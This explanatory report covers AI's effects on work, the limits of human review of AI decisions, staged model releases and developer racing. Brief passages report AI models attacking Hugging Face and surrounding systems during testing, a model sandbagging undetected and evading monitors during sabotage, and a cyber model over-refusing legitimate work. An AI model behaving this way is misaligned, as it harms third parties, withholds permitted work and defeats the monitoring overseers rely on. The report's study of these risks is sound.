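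Workers' average rating of how much they wanted automation was above 3 for 46.1% of the 844 tasks. In responses that rated a task 3 or higher, the most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work, selected in 69% of them. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3. One participant in that sector wanted AI to make their workflow less tedious but ruled out "content creation". Across all sectors, workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed, though the correlation was weak (−0.28).

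Shao and colleagues also asked how much people should stay involved, using a five-level Human Agency Scale. At H1, AI does the task alone. At H3, a person and AI work as equal partners and do better together than either would alone. At H5, AI cannot function without continuous human involvement. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers chose H3 most often. The study also had 52 AI experts rate the same tasks, and for 47.5% of the tasks, workers chose more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. The experts put 16 occupations mostly at H1, including computer programmers and travel agents.

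Shao and colleagues interpret this difference as a desire for more human agency, but their question does not quite support that. They asked how much collaboration a task would need to be completed effectively, so a travel agent who answered H3 may have been judging what AI could do rather than saying what she wanted. The answers also date from January to May 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. The ratings of which tasks to automate are easier to interpret, but a worker who is happy to let AI do her expense reports has not agreed to lose the paid hours she spent on them.

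Even so, the survey counts against protecting work by protecting whole jobs. People doing the same job often want to get rid of some tasks and keep others. Their employer cannot tell from a job title which tasks they want to keep, and if the tasks they enjoy are the cheapest to automate, the employer has little reason to ask.

### What has happened to jobs so far?

AI has not caused widespread job losses in the United States, but employment has fallen among young workers in the occupations most exposed to it. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how exposed their tasks were to language models, then divided them into five groups.

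After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the three least exposed. Employment in the most exposed jobs was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

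Firms mostly hired fewer young people. They did not dismiss more of them, and starting salaries hardly changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing knowledge from textbooks and written procedures than knowledge from experience, which would explain why beginners were affected first.

How people use AI also seems to matter. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where Claude users tended to hand over whole tasks. It did not fall similarly where users mostly worked with Claude, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly there. This fits the Turing Trap theory, but it is not independent support because Brynjolfsson is an author of both works. The usage data also cover only one company's product.

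Critics proposed other explanations as soon as the first version appeared in August 2025. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 | Clearly different from zero? |
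|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 points | Yes |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points | Yes |
| Remote work | 15.2 points | Yes |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 points | Borderline |
| All three | 8.0 points | No |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap on this measure. Leaving out technology firms and computer occupations also makes little difference, so a slump in technology hiring is not enough to explain the gap. The role of remote work is less settled, because Lambert and Schindler, using other data, found that it accounted for much more of the decline.

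Education could explain about half the gap. The pandemic disrupted schooling and may have left graduates less prepared for work. But exposed occupations employ many graduates because they use formal knowledge that AI can reproduce. Controlling for education might therefore remove part of AI's effect from the estimate, and the data are insufficient to determine how much.

Some of the decline was also a return to normal. Young people's employment in exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to other occupations early in the pandemic, then fell about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the boom. The other 17 came after November 2022 and took relative employment well below its level before the boom, which the end of the boom alone would not explain.

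The size of the gap is less certain for the country as a whole. A large national survey showed a gap of only 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, which might be due to chance, while the ADP data showed a gap of 13.2. The two sources gave similar results for professional, information and financial services but very different ones for education, health and public administration. ADP's records overrepresent large firms, so some young people may have found work at smaller ones.

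Several other studies have found little or no effect. Work by Yale's Budget Lab and the Economic Innovation Group, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, found no widespread decline in jobs exposed to AI. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, a 2025 paper by Humlum and Vestergaard, also found only small effects. A change among young workers can be hard to see in results for all workers, since the young make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young workers for exposed jobs in the United States and Britain. AI has probably begun to reduce entry-level hiring in some office jobs, but nobody has separated its effect from those of other changes after 2022.

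If that is right, people are losing access to the goods of work before their careers begin. A 45-year-old lawyer keeps her colleagues and reputation, while a graduate whom no firm hires never gets the years of practice he needs to become good at law.

### What could each remedy protect?

Income support directly replaces only the wage, not the four goods, but it can give people time to find them. Someone with a basic income could coach a youth team or spend years learning the cello. She could achieve excellence and find community, but she would contribute only if someone needed what she did. Amodei would consider a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. Before that, he favours measures such as wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job. An engineer who took a warehouse job would keep some of his income and might find good colleagues, but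 he would not be practising engineering.

Amodei thinks that meaning ultimately matters more than money but that policy cannot supply it directly. This understates what governments already do. Laws on working hours and retirement affect how much time people have for each other, and Gheaus and Herzog argue that labour-market rules favour people who care mainly about money.

Incentives to augment can protect all four goods if the job was worth having. The simplest is to tax labour and equipment at the same rate, because officials do not have to decide which AI counts as pro-worker. In the example above, a common rate leads the firm to keep its worker. But if the machine cost $45,000 before tax, the firm would replace her at any common rate. A subsidy for augmentation could go further, but companies would have an incentive to describe their automation as augmentation.

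Amodei also proposes tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs. These could help older workers but would not address most of the decline that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, since a firm could claim the incentive every year without hiring any graduates. Money for hiring and training beginners would fit the evidence better. Amodei says that Anthropic helps customers do more with their existing staff instead of focusing only on cutting costs. He gives no figures for how often that happens, and Anthropic earns money whichever approach customers take.

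Giving workers a say in how their employer adopts AI could protect the parts of a job whose value outsiders don't recognise. A design team, for example, might let AI do the scheduling and keep the drawing for itself. Gheaus and Herzog favour worker cooperatives and other forms of workplace democracy because colleagues who share power find it easier to form a community. But they also cite research on an urban crisis centre where staff had unequal political power despite their strong commitment to equality. Workplace votes also cannot protect a firm from cheaper competitors. And because job applicants have no vote, existing staff might save their own jobs by agreeing that AI should do the work of future recruits.

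Slower deployment protects the goods only for as long as it lasts, unless people can use the time to adjust. Suppose AI will halve employment in an occupation of 100,000 people, and 5% of them leave each year through retirement or by choice. If the change takes two years, about 40,000 people lose their jobs. If it takes 14 years, nobody has to lose a job, because enough people leave anyway. But employers would hire almost no beginners in those 14 years, so young people would benefit only if new kinds of work appeared and someone trained them to do it.

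Limits on frontier developers might not give workers even this much time. Employers could keep automating with existing models, so delaying the next model would protect only workers whom current models cannot replace. Extra time also helps people less if they lack the money to use it. An office manager with three months' savings cannot take a two-year nursing course, however slowly AI arrives, unless someone pays her rent while she studies.

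## Does human review of AI decisions keep people in control?

Many proposals for preserving human agency require a person to approve what an AI does. The European Union's data protection law, for example, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills and other policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. These policies rest on the assumption that people can oversee an algorithm reliably, but Green concluded that the vast majority of the evidence contradicts it.

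An approval step gives a person control only if they could realistically have decided otherwise. This requires time, competence, information, the authority to refuse and a workable alternative. Suppose a benefits office uses an AI to decide disability claims, and an officer has to approve each decision before the office sends it out. The officer can keep approving the AI's decisions even if one of these requirements is missing.

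| What the officer needs | How she can approve claims without it |
|---|---|
| Time | She has one minute for a file that takes ten minutes to read |
| Competence | She has not assessed a claim herself for years |
| Information | She sees the AI's verdict and a short summary but not the medical reports |
| Authority to refuse | She may reject a verdict, but her manager counts each rejection as a mistake |
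| A workable alternative | The office has dismissed everyone who assessed claims by hand, so a claim she takes away from the AI goes nowhere |

Seven of the 41 documents Green reviewed call for "meaningful" human input, but none defines it precisely. Under their combined criteria, reviewers should have the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on its advice. An office could train its reviewers to this standard and still send them far more files than they can read.

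### Can reviewers keep up?

If the officer works eight hours and needs ten minutes a case, she can examine 48 cases a day. If the AI decides 480 cases a day, she leaves nine in ten unread. She could open all of them by spending one minute on each, but she would miss most of what a ten-minute reading is meant to catch. Reading every file properly would take ten officers, and the office probably bought the AI to reduce staff costs.

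*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes similar pressure on human review at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

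The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Automated reviewers made up for much of the decline in human review, and their coverage rose from about 19% to 84%.

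Quality did not drop suddenly. Developers later reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, although He and colleagues warn that this measure does not capture slower damage, such as code that is hard to maintain. The company may have lost little so far by reviewing less. But fewer people now read the code, so fewer could explain what it does or notice a fault that the automated reviewers miss.

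The company was unusually keen on AI and set no spending limit for the tools, and its developers chose when to start using them. He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI itself multiplied output by about 1.5, which is less than the full doubling. Their figures on review are simple trends, so other changes at the company may have contributed to them.

Public code shows a less uniform decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 open-source projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. The review rate for "fleet operators", apparently people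 who direct many AI agents at once, fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. If reviewers inside frontier developers are similarly stretched, people may be losing track of how the next models are built.

### Automation bias

A reviewer with plenty of time may still defer to the AI. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system and scrutinise its output less. It leads people, including experts, to make errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which they follow the system's advice despite evidence that it is wrong.

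Green gives the example of London police, who judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were, although nobody required the officers to follow the system. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong.

People also reject good advice. Judges in several parts of the United States often override an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and these overrides have increased the number of people in detention. A judge may give public safety more weight than the algorithm's designers did, so not every override is a mistake. But that difference in priorities does not explain why judges often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

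Some of Green's evidence is less discouraging. An evaluation of a child-welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Green's article also predates ChatGPT, and officials can now ask an AI to explain its advice, which they could rarely do with a risk score.

Green also objects on political grounds that an approval step makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm and moves the blame to whoever approved the result. If the benefits office wrongly stops payments to a thousand people, the minister can point out that an officer approved every decision, even though she had only a minute to review each one.

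### Do people and AI decide better together?

If people could reliably tell good advice from bad, a person with an AI would do at least as well as the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, checked this by pooling 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which means that, if scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

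AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some entries may be wrong. The experiments also varied greatly, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular job. Still, Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024 in an almost entirely different set of studies, mostly on older kinds of AI.

The 2024 results depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that adding the AI improved results by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better, but adding a person reduced them by 0.54 when the AI was better. A reviewer who approved everything would score the same as the AI, so people working with a better AI must have changed its decisions and often made the results worse. As models improve, the AI will be better at more tasks.

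Research on whether AI improves doctors' diagnoses is mixed. In a randomised simulation, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians gave a correct diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with AI and 62.3% without. But *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians in which those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group.

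*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found in a classroom experiment that people and AI can do better together than either alone. The 69 participants played a game of repeatedly ordering stock for a shop. Each participant tried three ways of working, randomly paired with three products. The AI was a language model that was also given a standard ordering formula's recommendation.

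| Who makes the decision | Profit score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| AI alone | 0.482 |
| Person, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Person, advised by the AI | 0.534 |
| AI, with occasional guidance from a person | 0.464 |

People did best when they made every decision themselves with the AI's advice. They could step in when the AI misjudged the situation, such as by failing to detect a lost order. When they could only give the AI general guidance every four rounds, the results were no better than when it worked alone. Baek and colleagues estimate that, depending on the product, at least 30% to 60% of participants did better with the AI than either would have done alone.

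This was a game with three products, and the most successful arrangement needed a person involved in every decision. The benefits office cannot provide that at 480 cases a day. Good performance also doesn't prove that people are in control, because someone who accepted every recommendation from an excellent AI would score well without controlling anything.

### Do people lose the skills they need?

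An experienced reviewer may become worse at the work if an AI usually does it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of this in only one study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen.

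Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

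This observational study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have hurried, but the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting each patient. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also points to differences between the patients before and after, which statistical adjustment may not have removed.

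A later Norwegian trial did not find a loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the doctors' use of AI. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
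|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they were no better after using it than before. The experienced doctors hardly changed, but the confidence interval for them includes a fall of about five points, so the Norwegian result does not rule out a loss like the one in Poland. The two studies also used different AI products and measures. Loss of skill is a reasonable worry, but nobody has established how common or large it is.

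### Which designs could help?

Green would require agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to publish its reasons, including evidence for any human oversight it planned, and wait for public review and approval. To gather that evidence, the benefits office could put files with known errors in an officer's queue and count how many she caught. If she caught two in ten, the office would know that her approval meant little.

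The office could send its officer the cases where an error is most likely or would do the most harm. If the AI errs in 2% of cases, 480 decisions contain about ten errors, and 48 files picked at random contain about one. If software can pick 48 files that contain half the errors, the officer has a chance to catch about five. She also needs some random files, because otherwise nobody would read the cases that the software wrongly marks as safe. The evidence for this design is indirect. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, but they could not show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

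**Reversible actions.** A mistake matters less if people can undo it. The office could keep paying a claimant until any dispute is over, and a software company can restore the old version of its code. Reversal would not help with a missed cancer or a leaked medical file. A study by He and colleagues recorded how often developers reversed changes but did not test whether being able to reverse them made up for lighter review.

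Regular practice without AI may not be enough to preserve doctors' skills. In the Polish study, the centres still did nearly half their colonoscopies without AI after introducing it, but doctors' unaided detection rate fell anyway. If AI caused the fall, that much practice was not enough to prevent it. The study was not designed to test this, however, and a proper test would randomly assign doctors to different amounts of unaided work.

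Twelve of the laws and bills in Green's survey let people ask for human review after an automated decision. Green thinks this protects people poorly, because they have to act after the harm is done, many don't know how, and a remedy can take a long time. The person who hears the appeal may also be no better at judging the AI than the first reviewer. Having that person read the file before seeing the AI's decision should at least reduce automation bias. Green bases these objections on research into how people use algorithms and on the way appeals work, not on a trial of different appeal procedures.

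Green accepts that a general right to have a human decide instead of an AI may be unwise, although he thinks that decisions involving ethics and context require human judgement. His article does not test such a right, but the extra staffing is easy to estimate. If 5% of the 480 claimants opted out and an officer needed 40 minutes to decide a claim from scratch, the office would need two more full-time officers. The office would then keep people who can assess claims without the AI, and a reviewer who rejected the AI's verdict could send the claim to them. The right would be of little use if claimants had to wait six months for a person and one day for the AI, since most people who need the money could not wait that long.

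## How does a staged release work?

In a staged release, the developer expands access to a model in steps, adding users or functions, and uses the evidence from each step to decide whether to take the next. These checks come earlier than those of, for example, a benefits officer, who can catch an AI's mistakes only after her office has begun to use it. Iterative deployment applies the same idea to a series of models. The developer releases a somewhat better model, learns how people use and abuse it, and improves the safeguards for the next one.

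Suppose a developer has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. It might release the model like this:

1. Staff and outside experts measure what the model can do and try to get round its safeguards.
2. A small group of trusted testers, such as security teams at banks and browser makers, use it for real work under a legal agreement.
3. The public gets a version that refuses the riskiest requests, such as planning an attack on a power company.
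4. The developer admits more users, raises their usage limits and unblocks functions as evidence comes in.

Monitoring continues throughout the release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes software that monitors GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026. The software checks the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stops any that look unauthorised. If monitoring reveals a serious fault, the developer can return to the previous stage or withdraw the model.

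A staged release restrains a developer only if the developer says beforehand what would stop it from moving to the next stage. It could promise, for example, to go from 1,000 users to 100,000 only after 30 days in which nobody got the model to attack a system without permission. Developers' actual conditions are vaguer. OpenAI released Astra because it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Two people could read the same test results and disagree about whether they met that condition, and OpenAI itself decided whether they did.

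### How far does the comparison with drug trials go?

New medicines also reach people in steps. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. Phase 2 tests it on up to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase 3 usually compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. If a regulator then approves the drug, the company sells it and keeps looking for rare side effects.

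The groups have to grow because small ones miss rare harms. If a fault in an AI model seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has only about a 10% chance of producing at least one case. A trial with 30,000 users has a 95% chance, and would harm about three people. If 100 million people got the model at once, the fault would harm about 10,000.

However, a drug company needs a regulator's permission to start selling, while AI developers have mostly decided for themselves whether to release a model. Drug trials also have a comparison group, but if email fraud rises after a model's release, the developer has no similar world without the model to compare it with. Volunteers in a drug trial agree to take a risk, whereas a staged release can harm others who never agreed to it, such as a company whose website an AI agent attacks.

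A staged release can also miss deliberate misuse. Few patients try to make their medicine more dangerous, but criminals will try to do that with a model. Trusted testers are the people least likely to abuse it, so a month without incidents among them is weak evidence about what everyone else will do.

The comparison with drugs is weakest when something goes wrong after release. A drug company can stop production and recall its stock, and the pills already sold eventually run out. A developer that publishes weights in stages can cancel later releases, but it can't recall the weights it has already published, because anyone can copy them. In 2022, Stability AI began a staged release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by letting people use it on hosted machines before it published the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after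 the hosted release began.

### GPT-2

Staged release of language models began with GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. OpenAI had trained the model in four sizes, measured in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and published the smallest first.

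| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Its reasons for withholding the larger sizes |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four sizes, to help people build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A technical report and a template agreement for sharing models with researchers |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2's text |

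In August, OpenAI expected to publish the largest size within a few months. It warned that a research partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan, but it did not say how much misuse that would take.

Four research organisations studied the larger models. Cornell researchers asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The small difference between the two largest versions made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist material and got it to write propaganda for four ideologies, from white supremacy to anarchism.

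OpenAI also learned that detection was difficult. Its own detector recognised the largest model's text about 95% of the time, but OpenAI thought a working system might need at least 99.9% accuracy. If GPT-2 had written 10,000 of a million messages, and the detector was also wrong about 5% of the messages people wrote, it would catch 9,500 of GPT-2's messages and wrongly flag 49,500 from people.

After nine months, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that people were misusing GPT-2. Staff who monitored online forums found people discussing misuse, but few had the skills to do much. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, acknowledged that they would probably have missed state-backed groups. They also thought that GPT-2 needed a lot of human supervision to write convincing messages reliably. The apparent lack of misuse might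 therefore mean that the delay worked, or that GPT-2 wasn't much use to criminals.

Much of the useful evidence came from the partners rather than the public stages. Cornell could compare the largest model with the smaller ones only because it had access before the public did. During the public stages, OpenAI learned that people were using GPT-2 to complete code and correct grammar, and could look for abuse.

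OpenAI's delay also depended on what other developers did. By August 2019 it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November others had released larger models. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, partly to give later developers an example of a complete staged release. Solaiman and colleagues wanted AI organisations to communicate better, because OpenAI had mostly been unable to find out how close others were to replicating GPT-2.

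### Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI divided access by user and function instead of by model size. They also kept the weights private, so they could reverse a step of the release.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a restricted group so that the software industry would have time to prepare for its hacking abilities (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The partners were to use the model for defence, mainly by finding flaws in their own software before attackers did. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits towards the cost.

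The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Before releasing such a model to everyone, Anthropic wanted safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse and precise enough to allow legitimate work. As far as it knew, no developer had these safeguards yet.

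Anthropic later released the model in two versions, Fable 5.2 for general users and Mythos 5.2 for approved organisations. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, both are the same underlying model. Fable's safeguards block or limit its performance in risky areas. They seem to have little effect on its performance elsewhere. On one test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. In late November, more than seven months after the first restricted launch, still only organisations that Anthropic had vetted could use the full cybersecurity and biology functions. By default, they had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it could monitor for misuse.

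An export control directive from the US government required Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations with the government's approval. The suspension shows that a developer that holds a model's weights can withdraw it after release. It also shows how little control customers have, since a hospital that had built its security around one of the models could have lost access without any say in the decision.

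### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI put Astra on general sale much faster. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release in August, when early tests suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached that level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, Astra produced a file that gave it control of a computer when someone opened the file in a browser.

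On 3 September OpenAI released Astra to selected organisations and planned to release it to paying customers and outside developers within days. Access to its cyber functions depended on who the user was.

| Who | What they could use |
|---|---|
| Paying customers, from September | Astra, with advanced cyber requests blocked |
| A small group of testers, from launch | Astra's most advanced cyber functions |
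| Approved defenders in Daybreak Blue, after those testers | Astra for defensive security work |
| Selected customers in Daybreak Red, from 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find and exploit flaws |

Daybreak is OpenAI's access programme for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists the conditions for access: proof of identity, monitoring, limits on what the customer may do, and a legal statement that the work is authorised. From September, individual members also needed a physical security key to log in. OpenAI planned to open GPT-6 Cyber to all approved Daybreak Red customers within weeks, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

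Even a wait of a few days annoyed customers. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that chief executive Sam Altman apologised for the staggered launch and promised broader access soon. A developer that wanted a stage to last three months would face much more pressure from customers.

### Do small steps find faults and buy time?

OpenAI's cyber models offer some evidence that developers learn from one release to the next. Security researchers complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing legitimate work. On OpenAI's own test, that model completed 57.3% of advanced requests, and its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95%. Safeguards for general users improved too. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the time and Astra refused 91.5%. OpenAI's other safeguards would have to stop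 the remaining 8.5%.

The most serious fault of 2026 appeared before any of these stages could have caught it, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing. OpenAI later built a simulation in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed a known fault, but weaker evidence about faults that nobody has seen yet.

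Future faults may also be harder to spot. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitoring software checks. When researchers told it to, Astra could do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors while carrying out certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI stresses that it had told the model to hide in most of these cases, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But a staged release depends on evidence from each step, so a model that can hide its faults could pass through every step.

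Project Glasswing gave some software companies several months to adapt. Anthropic found that checking and repairing flaws had become slower than finding them, and attackers can still use a reported flaw until someone fixes it. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards, so the software companies had to make their repairs before then.

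The releases of 2026 were gradual for hacking but nearly immediate for most other uses, so schools, employers and legislatures got almost no extra time. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Astra went from selected organisations to general sale in days. That may be long enough to notice a malfunction, but not to learn whether pupils are studying less or firms are hiring fewer graduates.

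### Does each release spur rivals?

When a company releases a new model, competitors learn what is possible and have a reason to hurry. OpenAI introduced its restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber about three weeks after Anthropic released Mythos Preview (Çelebi, 2026, *OpenAI expands Trusted Access program with GPT-5.5-Cyber*). Three weeks is very little time to train and test a new model, so Anthropic's launch may have affected the timing of OpenAI's announcement more than it affected the underlying research.

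A restricted release can still encourage imitation. In 2019 a group including students at Brown University published a model similar to GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding its largest version, partly to show it was feasible. Developers could avoid this by keeping a new model secret, but then software companies would have no warning that they needed to repair their systems. For that reason staged release is better than secrecy, though it can't stop a rival from releasing a similar model to everyone at once.

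### Who gets early access?

Restricted access favours whoever the developer chooses. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. By June 2026 it had given access to about 200 organisations, at most about one in a thousand of those. A large bank among the partners could search its systems with Mythos Preview, while a small competitor had to use weaker tools.

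Some security researchers approved for Daybreak Blue also complain that its limits leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. This may be because Daybreak Blue access makes little difference to advanced cyber requests. In OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and only 2.0% with Daybreak Blue access. Many of those requests were for ways to break into systems, which OpenAI meant to withhold from most defenders, but a defender may need a working attack to prove that a flaw is serious.

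The advantage is easiest to justify when the partner maintains widely used software. If the Linux Foundation gets a flaw fixed, the repair also protects people who don't use Mythos. For defenders who can't afford the tools, OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers $1 billion in credits. Someone still has to choose the early users, and *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to do this. Testers could then publish criticism without fear of losing their access, and a small hospital could apply to a board that isn't trying to win large customers.

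### Can a slow release hide fast internal use?

The developer can use the full model while the public waits. *AI Behind Closed Doors* points out that outside researchers know least about models used only inside a company. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), most legal obligations begin only when a developer releases a system externally. Internal use also generates none of the public complaints that push companies to fix problems.

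A longer staged release can widen the gap between internal and public models, even if every stage is sensible. Suppose a developer uses a model internally for two months and then restricts it to trusted testers for another six. The public first gets access after eight months, when staff may already be using its successor.

A developer can also stage its internal use. OpenAI now requires a model like Astra to pass an alignment test before staff use it, and monitors all of the model's activity inside the company. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some frontier training for two weeks, and it did not restart a large training run until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place. These checks address the danger from the model itself, but they do not narrow the gap.

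Releasing everything sooner would narrow the gap, but it would also give attackers the functions that the stages are meant to withhold. A waiting period like Anthropic's 14 days would instead slow the internal work. Developers could also tell the public more without giving anyone access. Each time staff began using a stronger model, the developer could publish its test scores, how many people were using it and for what kinds of work.

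## Why do developers race when they say they want to slow down?

A developer that slows its internal work bears all the losses from the delay but shares any gain in safety with everyone else. Its rivals may also use the time to overtake it. Companies can therefore race even when each would rather that all of them slowed down. A simple example from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how this happens.

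### A game with two developers

Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to build their next model carefully or fast. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for each developer, counting profit, safety and whatever else they care about.

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 3, B gets 10 |
| A goes fast | A gets 10, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

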